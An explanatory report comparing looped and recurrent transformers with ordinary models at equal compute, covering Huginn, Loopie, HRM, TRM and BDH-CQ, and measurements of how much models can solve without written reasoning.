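Looped models usually predict text slightly worse than ordinary models trained with the same number of FLOPs. They do worst on questions that test stored facts. The difference is smaller on reasoning tests, where some looped models have matched or beaten ordinary ones. Loopie, a 2026 model with two loops, is the main challenge to this pattern.

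Many of the most impressive results for looped models come from comparisons with ordinary models that have the same number of parameters. The looped model does more computation in these comparisons, so it would be expected to perform better. A stricter test gives the ordinary model the same training FLOPs by adding layers or training text.

### How Huginn works

Huginn, the model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues trained on 800 billion tokens, has three parts. Two entry layers (P) turn the text into hidden states, four core layers (R) run in a loop, and two exit layers (C) produce the probabilities for the next token. For input x and r loops, the calculation is

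e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The core receives both e and its own previous output on every loop. If e entered only through the starting state, its influence could fade over successive loops. The random start encourages the model to reach the same final state wherever it begins, just as an iterative equation solver should reach the same solution from any initial guess.

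The number of loops during training is also random, so that people can choose it later. For each small batch, the software draws

τ from a normal distribution with mean log(32) − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2

r from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ, plus 1

The average is about 33 loops. Most draws are lower, but about one in 20 exceeds 64. To limit memory use, backpropagation covers only the last eight loops.

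Geiping and colleagues' first two attempts to train Huginn failed. In the first, each loop made the hidden states at different positions more alike, until the model had the same state for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt succeeded with a learning rate ten times lower and a different form of normalisation, the step that keeps the numbers in each layer within a stable range.

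### Where Huginn's accuracy flattens

The table shows the percentage of questions that Huginn answered correctly with different numbers of loops. All five tests are multiple choice, and guessing would score 25%.

| Test | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
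| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

SciQ scores barely change after eight loops, and scores on the other tests barely change after 16. Going from 16 to 32 loops almost doubles the computation and adds at most 0.6 points on any of these tests.

The number of loops after which accuracy stops improving also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Huginn seems to use extra loops partly to extract information from the prompt.

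Loops matter more on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Huginn solved none of the problems with one loop and 35% or 42% with 32 loops, depending on how the scoring program extracted the answer. The model also writes out its working in this version of the test, so the loops improved written reasoning rather than replacing it. A version of Huginn with parameters averaged over the last part of training scored 47.2% with 64 loops, only one or two points more than it did with 32.

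### Huginn against ordinary models

Geiping and colleagues measured the effect of looping by comparing Huginn, their looped model, with a model that had the same number of parameters and the same training data but ran its core only once. After 180 billion training tokens, Huginn solved about 10% of GSM8K problems and the single-pass model about 2%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall, the scores were closer, at 80.6% and 73.2%.

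This comparison matches parameters and training text but not compute. Huginn's training used about as many FLOPs per token as a 32-billion-parameter transformer's, roughly nine times as many as the twin's. The comparison shows that the loops improve the model, but not that they use compute better than extra layers would.

Geiping and colleagues also list scores for an early checkpoint of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Like Huginn, this checkpoint had trained on 800 billion tokens, and the two models used nearly the same number of training FLOPs. When answering, Huginn with 32 loops uses about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as OLMo 2, though it has about a ninth as many parameters.

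| Test | Huginn, 32 loops | OLMo 2 32B, early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.2 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag | 65.2 | 79.9 |
| MMLU | 31.4 | 59.5 |
| GSM8K with written steps (two ways of scoring) | 32.6 / 34.6 | 26.8 / 32.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 24.8 | 19.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 23.2 | 17.7 |

OLMo 2 is far ahead on general knowledge, but Huginn leads on mathematics and programming. Looping may explain this difference, but so may Huginn's training data, which Geiping and colleagues deliberately filled with mathematics and code. They acknowledge that a precise comparison at equal FLOPs still needs to be done.

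An open-book test supports the idea that Huginn mainly lacks facts. When the prompt included a relevant fact, Huginn's score on a set of science questions rose from 38.2% to 49.2%. The score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 rose from 46.2% to 53.4%, so the gap between them narrowed by almost half.

Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues, who released Ouro in 2025, report that its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. But with four loops, the larger version needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters. In their controlled experiments, looping improved how well a model combined facts but not how many it could store. This fits Huginn's results, since using a parameter more often doesn't let it hold more information.

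### N times the parameters or N loops?

Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues ran an earlier test at equal compute in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025). They ran the same four layers between 1 and 12 times and compared each looped model with an ordinary one of the same depth. For example, four layers run 12 times competed against 48 different layers, which have 12 times the parameters but need the same FLOPs per token. Accuracy followed the same simple rule in both kinds of model:

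accuracy = α × log(depth) + β

Each doubling of depth therefore adds about the same number of points. The ratio of the two α values measures how much of the benefit of real layers a model gets from loops, and it varies by type of task. The looped models were worse than the ordinary models at predicting text and recalling facts, but came close to them or beat them on reasoning tests.

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured more precisely how well loops substitute for parameters. They trained 116 models at six compute budgets, all 20 layers deep counting repeats. Two entry layers and two exit layers ran once each. The 16 layers of depth between them came from 16 different layers run once, eight run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. Models of the same width therefore needed nearly the same FLOPs per token, both in training and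 in use, and differed mainly in parameter count.

Schwethelm and colleagues then fitted a formula for the size of the ordinary model that would predict text equally well after training on the same number of tokens:

effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_loop

N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_loop is the number inside it, and r is the number of loops. Repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one if φ were 1, and extra loops would add nothing if it were 0. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

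| Loops | Parameters at the same width | Layers' worth from each looped layer | Increase in prediction error at equal training FLOPs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | – |
| 2 | 61% | 1.4 | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.9 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 31% | 2.6 | 0.09–0.12 |

The last column compares the best model of each kind at each budget. A nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits, and an increase of 0.06 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 6% less probability. Making up that difference takes a lot of compute. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion. Looping therefore took about 1.7 times the FLOPs for the same text and the same result.

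In a larger test using about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment, the model with four loops was still 0.061 nats behind. This is strong evidence that N times the parameters beats N loops at predicting text, although these models are tiny by commercial standards.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker. Schwethelm and colleagues found that looping hurt performance on tests of knowledge and reading comprehension, though less than it hurt text prediction. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the differences between looped and ordinary models were no larger than those between repeated runs. Their models may have been too small to show a reasoning advantage like the one Saunshi and colleagues found, or looping may give no such advantage at this scale.

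The exchange rate, φ, also depends on how the model is trained. When Schwethelm and colleagues backpropagated through only the last half of the loops, φ fell to 0.38. Prediction still improved, because each training step used less compute and the savings allowed training on more text, but each loop contributed less. Huginn's developers limited backpropagation in a similar way, so their training may have left its loops weaker than they could be.

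φ rose to 0.65 when the models passed two parallel states between loops instead of one and learned how to mix them. With this change, models with two loops matched or beat the ordinary models at some compute budgets. But the ordinary models didn't get a comparable upgrade, so this doesn't yet show that looping is better.

Looping makes more sense when a developer can't add parameters. *Parcae* (2026) fixes the number of parameters and tests how best to use additional training FLOPs. The best policy increases both the number of loops and the amount of training text. This is consistent with the result from Schwethelm and colleagues, because the ordinary model that won their comparison had more parameters, which *Parcae* doesn't allow.

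### Does Loopie overturn the rule?

Gao and colleagues accept that a model with N times the parameters usually beats one that loops N times, and present Loopie as the exception. Its larger version has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion for each token. They report that Loopie substantially outperforms ordinary transformers trained with the same compute budget, including one with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token.

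The active parameters give a rough idea of what this comparison matches:

| | Loopie, 2 loops | Ordinary model in the comparison | Ordinary model with twice Loopie's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | 20 billion | 30 billion | 40 billion |
| Active parameters, counting repeats | About 4 billion | 3 billion | 4 billion |
| Relative arithmetic per token | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Loopie does about a third more arithmetic per token than the model it was compared with, both in training and in use. If both models used the same number of training FLOPs, Loopie must have trained on about a quarter less text, which would make its better result more impressive. But "compute budget" can also mean chip time. If Gao and colleagues matched chip time, some of Loopie's advantage may come from its layer order, which suits the training hardware, and the result doesn't show that a repeated layer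 is worth as much as a new one.

A direct test of the rule would compare Loopie with the model in the last column, with both trained on the same text. Beating a model with 1.5 times the parameters doesn't show that looping twice is better than doubling the parameters.

Loopie still gives some reason to think that the exchange rate could be better in mixture-of-experts models. Geiping and colleagues suggested in 2025 that looping and mixtures of experts would complement each other, with the experts storing information and the loops helping the model reason with it. When the second loop selects different experts, it uses some parameters that the first loop didn't and reuses the rest. Schwethelm and colleagues tested ordinary transformers, in which every loop used the same parameters.

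The rule therefore holds for text prediction in small ordinary transformers, but we don't yet know whether it holds for reasoning or for mixture-of-experts models. We can't tell from Loopie's scores after further training, because Gao and colleagues also used a new post-training method to develop its reasoning.

### How many loops are useful?

Huginn averaged more than 30 loops in training, Ouro uses four and Loopie two. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter programming models with one, two, three and four loops, on 18 trillion tokens each, to test how the number of loops affects performance. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, and the last column averages ten programming and tool-use tests.

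| Loops | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.1 | 27.4 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 84.1 | 35.4 | 64.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 24.5 | 22.4 | 34.3 |

Yang and colleagues matched the one-loop and two-loop models on parameters and training text, so the two-loop model used about twice the FLOPs, both in training and in use. They didn't train an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model for comparison. The second loop raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 21.4 points, but the experiment doesn't show whether adding a loop is the best use of the extra compute.

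The third loop made the model worse despite the extra compute. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their method of running loops in parallel. To avoid waiting, the method has each loop after the first use the previous loop's state from one position earlier instead of from the current token. They found that this mismatch stayed about the same from loop to loop, while the benefit of each further loop shrank.

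That explanation is plausible, but the measurements behind it are less precise than they look. Yang and colleagues calculate that the harm from the mismatch is 30 to 45 times the benefit of a loop. They measure the harm as a distance between hidden states and the benefit as a change in output probabilities, so the ratio has no clear meaning. They also trained only one model for each loop count, so it is hard to tell how much of the 37-point fall on SWE-bench Verified is due to chance. Huginn has no such mismatch and kept improving well beyond two loops. The two-loop limit is therefore probably specific to this design, and it is weak evidence about looped models in general.

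Unstable training can also limit the number of loops. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model that ran six layers three times had a perplexity of 27.6 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). Some runs with six, nine and twelve loops had perplexities above 1,300, which means they failed to learn the text. *Parcae* and DeepLoop, another 2026 design, were designed to keep training stable with more loops, and Fu and colleagues have worked on the same problem.

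Even stable loops appear to have a ceiling. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares three formulas for how many parameters' worth of benefit the loops add. Each formula had to predict results for loop counts that the researchers had left out when fitting it. The error was 0.257 for a formula in which every loop adds the same amount and 0.031 for a power law like the one Schwethelm and colleagues used. It was only 0.009 for a formula with a maximum:

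added parameters = κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/κ₂))

κ₁ sets the maximum and κ₂ sets how quickly the model approaches it. *Parcae* reports the same pattern when a trained model runs more loops at the time of use, where the improvement levels off in a predictable way. A developer could therefore not keep increasing a model's ability just by raising its loop count, as people can to some extent by letting a model write for longer.

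### Loops together with written reasoning

Yang and colleagues also tested whether loops and written reasoning are substitutes or complements, the question that nostalgebraist raised. They fine-tuned a version of the two-loop model to write out its reasoning before answering. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored 26.9 points higher than the version that answers directly. On four other programming tests, it scored 2.7 to 6.6 points higher.

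| LiveCodeBench score | Answers directly | Writes its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One loop | 27.4% | No score given |
| Two loops | 35.4% | 62.3% |

The second loop alone added 8.0 points, while written reasoning alone did not improve the one-loop model, Yang and colleagues state. Using both added 34.9 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the methods reinforce each other, with text dividing a problem into steps and the loop improving the work on each step.

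The argument depends on the missing score for the one-loop model with written reasoning. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains only if that score is below 54.3%. It may well be, but it would be surprising if writing out its reasoning added nothing, since DeepSeek and others have achieved large gains that way with ordinary transformers. If the fine-tuning failed on the one-loop model, we can learn little from the result about how loops and text interact.

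Loops and written reasoning still look more like complements than substitutes, because written reasoning clearly helped a model that already had a second loop. But combining them doesn't necessarily save compute. Yang and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so it is unclear whether the second loop shortened the answers enough to offset the compute it added. Their result suggests that developers could use loops to make written reasoning better, with more compute per token.

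### Does Huginn reason in steps?

If Huginn's loops work like a hidden chain of thought, its hidden states should contain intermediate results in the right order. For (4 + 5) × 3, the number 9 should become prominent in an early loop and 27 in a later one. Researchers can check this by passing the state after each loop through the model's output layers to see which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there.

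In 2025, Wenquan Lu and colleagues looked for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn as it solved arithmetic problems, tracking how highly the model ranked the intermediate and final results after each step. They found limited evidence of one. What they could read also varied with the layer and the decoding method, so a result that seemed to appear or disappear might only reflect the choice of method. In their tests, more loops improved the answers slightly, but Huginn remained well behind models that wrote out their steps.

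Intermediate results could also exist in a form that these methods miss. Geiping and colleagues plotted how Huginn's hidden states moved from loop to loop and found that the states for many tokens settled at a fixed point. Others, such as those for the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, kept circling, and some drifted steadily in one direction. Ordinary transformers sometimes use circular patterns for arithmetic, so the circling could be part of a calculation, but they didn't test whether the movement affects the answer.

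In one test, Huginn stopped looping on a token once another loop barely changed its prediction. It averaged 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. If each loop performed one step of a calculation, we might expect mathematics to need more. These averages include many easy tokens, so a few difficult ones could still have used the loops for calculation. On the present evidence, though, Huginn's loops look more like repeated refinement of a prediction than separate reasoning steps.

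## What do small recurrent puzzle solvers show about cost?

Recurrent models with a few million parameters have solved hard Sudokus and mazes on which far larger language models scored zero. In 2026, the company Pathway reported a recurrent model that attempts visual reasoning puzzles for less than a tenth of a cent each. These are the largest savings reported for latent reasoning, but each model handles only one type of puzzle, so specialisation could account for much of the saving.

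### Two modules and an outer loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a model (HRM) with 27 million parameters. It has a fast module and a slow one, each a small transformer with four layers. For a puzzle x, the two modules update their hidden states z like this:

z_fast ← f_fast(z_fast, z_slow, x), at every step

z_slow ← f_slow(z_slow, z_fast), after every second step

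A single recurrent network often settles into a state that further steps hardly change. In HRM, each update of the slow module changes the fast module's input, which is meant to keep the fast module computing.

One pass of HRM runs the fast module four times and the slow module twice, for 24 layer-steps, then outputs the whole answer grid at once. An outer loop feeds both modules' states back in for up to 16 passes, or 384 layer-steps, and the model writes no text between passes. After every training pass, the software compares the answer with the correct one and updates the parameters.

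Wang, Li and colleagues trained a separate HRM for each type of puzzle on about 1,000 examples, without pretraining or written reasoning. A good solver program has to backtrack 22 times on average to solve a Sudoku-Extreme puzzle. In Maze-Hard, the task is to find the shortest route through a 30 × 30 maze. Each ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version of ARC-AGI, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

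### One network with two layers

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced both modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps a current answer y and a working state z:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

Three such rounds make one pass, and 16 passes make 672 layer-steps. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
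|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary transformer, same examples | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Not disclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |

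Much of TRM's gain came from how it was trained. HRM backpropagates through only the last run of each module. When Jolicoeur-Martineau extended backpropagation to a whole round, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 56.5% to 87.4%. Using four layers with fewer repeats lowered accuracy to 79.5%, perhaps because a larger network overfits 1,000 examples.

The version with attention uses about as much compute on a Sudoku as DeepSeek-R1 uses to write five tokens. It runs its network 336 times over the 81 cells, which takes about 336 × 2 × 7 million × 81 = 3.8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs.

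A specialized solver can use little compute without latent reasoning, though. The program that Wang, Li and colleagues used to measure the Sudokus' difficulty also solves them, and it has no learned parameters. A language model that can run code could write a similar program. The zeros in the table therefore show only that these language models couldn't solve the Sudokus by searching in text.

### What ARC Prize found inside HRM

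ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, tested HRM on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. HRM scored 32%, down from 41% on the public tasks. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* also reports what happened when researchers changed one part of the system at a time.

| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
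| Two outer passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight outer passes instead of one | About twice as high |
| Training on the 400 evaluation tasks only | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |
| 30 altered copies | Within 4% of the maximum |

The two-speed design therefore contributed little. Even the 5 points may reflect HRM's extra compute, since the two models were matched only on parameters. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) reports a similar result on Sudoku, where a single eight-layer module run repeatedly did about as well as the two-module design.

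The outer loop mattered far more, but mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Running the trained model for more passes added less. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found the same pattern in TRM, which scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% at the end. So these models don't seem to work through a long hidden chain of reasoning on ARC-AGI.

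Sudoku gives better evidence that the repeated steps help solve the puzzle. An HRM trained with at most eight passes solved more Sudokus when it ran for 16. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that recurrent transformers steadily corrected errors over 16 steps, while an ordinary transformer stayed above 30 wrong cells. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that extra steps help less on ARC-AGI because its solutions need only a few transformations.

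### Where the model learns the rule

The drop from 41% to 31% shows how much HRM depends on training on the tasks it will face. When HRM answers, its input is one grid and a learned vector, called the puzzle ID, that identifies the task. The input doesn't include the example pairs, so HRM can learn the task's rule only by training on them beforehand. This isn't cheating, because the training data leaves out the test answers. But HRM can't attempt a new task until it has been trained on that task's examples.

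TRM works the same way. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced its puzzle IDs with blank or random ones, its score fell from 40% to zero.

The recurrent model therefore finds a rule mostly through parameter updates during training, before it starts on the test grid. ARC Prize (2025) describes an even smaller system, CompressARC, that goes further by training from scratch on each puzzle. It has 76,000 parameters, trains for about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card, and solves 20% of the tasks.

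The altered copies are rotated, flipped, recoloured or shifted versions of a task. They provide extra training data, and when solving a task the model can answer up to 1,000 copies and take a vote. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM scored 29.25% with a single answer and 40% with the full vote. At the settings Jolicoeur-Martineau gives, one answer on a 30 × 30 grid takes about as much arithmetic as 57 tokens from DeepSeek-R1. A thousand answers take about as much arithmetic as 57,000 tokens, so voting removes most of the saving. ARC Prize found that HRM needed far fewer votes to do nearly as well.

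### BDH-CQ

Pathway's model removes the need to train on each new task. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a system with 150 million parameters that reads the example pairs when it gets the task, as a language model would. Each pair updates a recurrent memory S. The model then refines a separate working state H for the new grid:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, example t)

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

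After the last step, the model decodes H into an answer. The parameters stay fixed throughout, and the training data excludes the example pairs from the evaluation tasks.

BDH-CQ solved 118 (29.5%) of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, with two attempts at each. Each task took about 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip, which costs about $0.0007 at $3 an hour. Co-authors from New York University and the Polish group Bielik AI reproduced the score without access to the model's parameters. This is a useful check but not an independent one, and Pathway keeps the details of the design and training recipe secret.

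More latent computation raised the score from 21% at low effort to 29.5% at high effort. Low effort cut the cost by only 22%.

The model's skills don't always extend to larger versions of a problem. Engdahl and colleagues showed it how to sort two to four coloured bars, then tested it on longer rows. It was nearly perfect up to five bars, but solved only 8 of 24 problems with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. In a rerun of the eight-bar test, one eight-bar example raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24.

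### What a puzzle costs

The table sets the small models beside language models on ARC-AGI-1. The figures for HRM and TRM come from ARC Prize's own runs.

| System | Score | Cost per task | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% | $0.0007 | Chip time to answer |
| HRM | 32% | $1.48 | Training and answering |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low effort) | 34.2% | $0.040, later about $0.008 | API price |
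| TRM | 40% | $1.76 | Training and answering |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 | API price |

HRM and TRM are expensive by this measure. HRM cost 37 times as much per task as Luna at its original price and scored slightly lower. TRM cost 10 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash Preview and solved fewer than half as many tasks. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports the Gemini score and cost.

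The training cost of HRM and TRM can be spread over only a few hundred puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM for ARC-AGI on four H100 chips for about three days, or 288 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that is about $864, or $2.16 for each of 400 tasks. Another 400 tasks would require more training. A language model costs far more to train, but its developer can spread the cost over billions of requests.

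BDH-CQ can take on new tasks without retraining, so it is the real candidate for a large saving. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that it was 57 times cheaper than Luna. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduced the ratio to 11. A company can cut a price without changing how much computation its model does, so the ratio is a poor guide to compute. An API price also has to cover idle chips, staff and profit, while Pathway counts only the seconds its chip was working and leaves out training. If training had cost $1,000 and the model answered only these 400 tasks, each task would cost another $2.50.

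*BDH-CQ* gives a second cost for the same score. In a comparison of effort settings, the standard setting solved 118 tasks at $0.00265 each. At that cost, BDH-CQ is only about three times cheaper than Luna after the price cut.

The scores also aren't strictly comparable. ARC Prize uses hidden tasks to verify models from companies such as OpenAI, so Luna's 34.2% probably comes from different tasks. HRM scored 9 points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones.

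We can make a rough comparison in FLOPs. An H200 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so BDH-CQ used no more than about 8.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per task. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tracks AI models and their prices, lists Luna at $6 per million output tokens at launch, so its $0.040 per task paid for at most about 6,700 output tokens. A model with 60 billion active parameters would need 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to generate that many. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Luna's size, and BDH-CQ may have used only a fraction of the chip's capacity, so either model could have used less compute.

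### What carries over to general reasoning

Training on the same kind of puzzle they are tested on gives the small models a large advantage. BDH-CQ was trained only on ARC-style puzzles, including the ARC-AGI-1 training set, several public collections of generated tasks, and private examples. Language models have probably seen ARC puzzles too, since ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour codes correctly without being given them in the prompt. But such puzzles are a tiny part of a language model's training data.

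For every token, a language model also runs parameters that store its knowledge of law, chemistry and Portuguese, whether or not the puzzle needs them. A puzzle solver has no such parameters. The fixed grid also saves compute, because the solver can fill in all the cells at once without producing sentences.

The most transferable finding is probably that repeating a small network, and correcting it after every pass, let it learn a search that a network of fixed depth learned poorly or not at all. The ordinary transformer solved no Sudokus after training on the same 1,000 examples as HRM, and only 16.9% after training on 3.8 million. But correcting every pass requires a known answer in a fixed format, and Ge and Liao point out that ordinary language has no single correct state for a model to converge on. TRM also gives only one answer to each question, so GRPO would have no varied attempts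 to compare.

Early evidence suggests that similar designs can handle language. Engdahl and colleagues cite HRM-Text, a billion-parameter language model that uses HRM's two-speed recurrence and did well on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. They also say BDH-CQ's architecture scales like a transformer in early pretraining experiments with up to 600 billion parameters, but they give no data. Neither claim shows that a general model would have the same low cost per puzzle.

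The HRM, TRM and BDH-CQ papers compare their models with large general-purpose language models, and the HRM and TRM papers also include a small transformer that answers directly. None of them includes a small model that reasons in text. To separate the effect of latent reasoning from that of specialisation, researchers could train such a model on the same puzzles and compare it with a recurrent model at equal FLOPs.

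## How much can language models already work out without writing?

When Claude Opus 4.5 has to answer immediately, it solves about half of the competition mathematics problems that would take a strong high school student three to four minutes. It solves far more when it can write out its reasoning first. The score without written reasoning is called no-CoT performance, and it measures how much an ordinary transformer can do within the fixed depth of a forward pass. Forms of internal recurrence, such as loops and continuous thoughts, have to improve on this baseline.

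### Answering at once

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured how well models solve math problems without writing out their reasoning. He collected 907 mostly easy problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle school competition, and most of the rest from Hungarian high school competitions. In each prompt, he told the model to reply with only a number and included ten problems answered that way. For Anthropic's models, he also started the reply with "Answer:", so the model's next token had to begin the answer. He couldn't do this with other companies' models, so he put "Answer:" at the end of the prompt instead.

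He also tried giving the models more text to process before they answered. One version of the prompt stated the problem five times. Another included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Text like these numbers, which contains nothing useful, is called filler.

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated five times | Problem, then counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.7% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
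| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

With 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6%.

To turn these scores into a time horizon, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for AIME. With each problem stated five times, the model solved about half of those rated at three to four minutes. In that range, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (8). The horizon of about 3.5 minutes is approximate because the times are a model's guesses, not measurements of real students.

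Memorised answers could inflate a test like this. On older competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90% without reasoning and did no worse on the hard ones, which suggests it had seen the answers. On Greenblatt's problems, its success rate fell steadily as the difficulty rose, so memorisation probably explains less of that result.

When Opus 4.5 can write and use tools, its 50% time horizon on METR's tasks is 5 hours 20 minutes, about 90 times as long as without writing. The two sets of tasks differ too much for this ratio to measure exactly what writing adds, but it is large enough to show that current models depend heavily on writing.

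### How much more layers would help

In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) used experiments with open-weight models to estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT horizon. One of the researchers has cautioned that the experiments had several confounders and that the precise number is uncertain.

If the estimate were right, the horizon would grow as a power of the number of layers, L:

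horizon ∝ L^(log 2 / log 1.3) = L^2.64

If the formula held, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about 6, from 3.5 minutes to 22. A model with 8.4 times as many layers could do 16 hours of work without writing anything. But the formula is not reliable enough to support that last estimate, because deeper models usually also have more parameters and more training, which may account for some of the gain credited to their layers.

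The formula also doesn't apply directly to loops. In tests by Schwethelm and colleagues, running a layer twice improved text prediction only about as much as using 1.4 different layers.

Performance without chain-of-thought is also hard to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that a model told to answer immediately may perform below its ability. Researchers could train it to answer without writing, but heavy training might give it abilities it didn't have before. Scores also depend on the prompt. In Greenblatt's tests, stating the problem five times raised Opus 4.5's score by 6 points.

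### Dots in place of reasoning

A chain of thought may help a model in two ways. The written steps hold intermediate results, and they also give the model more positions at which to compute. Filler separates these benefits because it provides only the extra positions.

Researchers tried filler on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 in 2023 and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) then showed that a transformer can learn to use filler if the task suits it. In the paper's task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short rows of digits and must determine whether any three rows add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 15, 72, 23 and 48, the answer is yes, because the first three rows give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

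Twelve rows contain 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. With enough dots between the list and the answer, the model can work on all the pairs at the same time:

1. At each dot, one layer adds up a different pair of rows.
2. The next layer checks whether any third row would bring that pair's sum to zero.
3. At the answer position, attention checks whether any dot found a match.

A four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved the task perfectly with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. To get this result, Pfau and colleagues had to mix the dots in training with written solutions that listed every pair in a fixed order, so that no step depended on an earlier one. The model did not learn to use the dots effectively from solutions in which later steps used earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning.

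Recent large models can use filler without any such training. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model Greenblatt found to benefit measurably from filler or repetition. The content of the filler hardly matters, since Opus 4.5 scored 50% with dots and 51% with either numbers or meaningless Latin. Filler doesn't help every model. On generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% with neither filler nor repetition, 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem, and 31.8% when the prompt contained filler.

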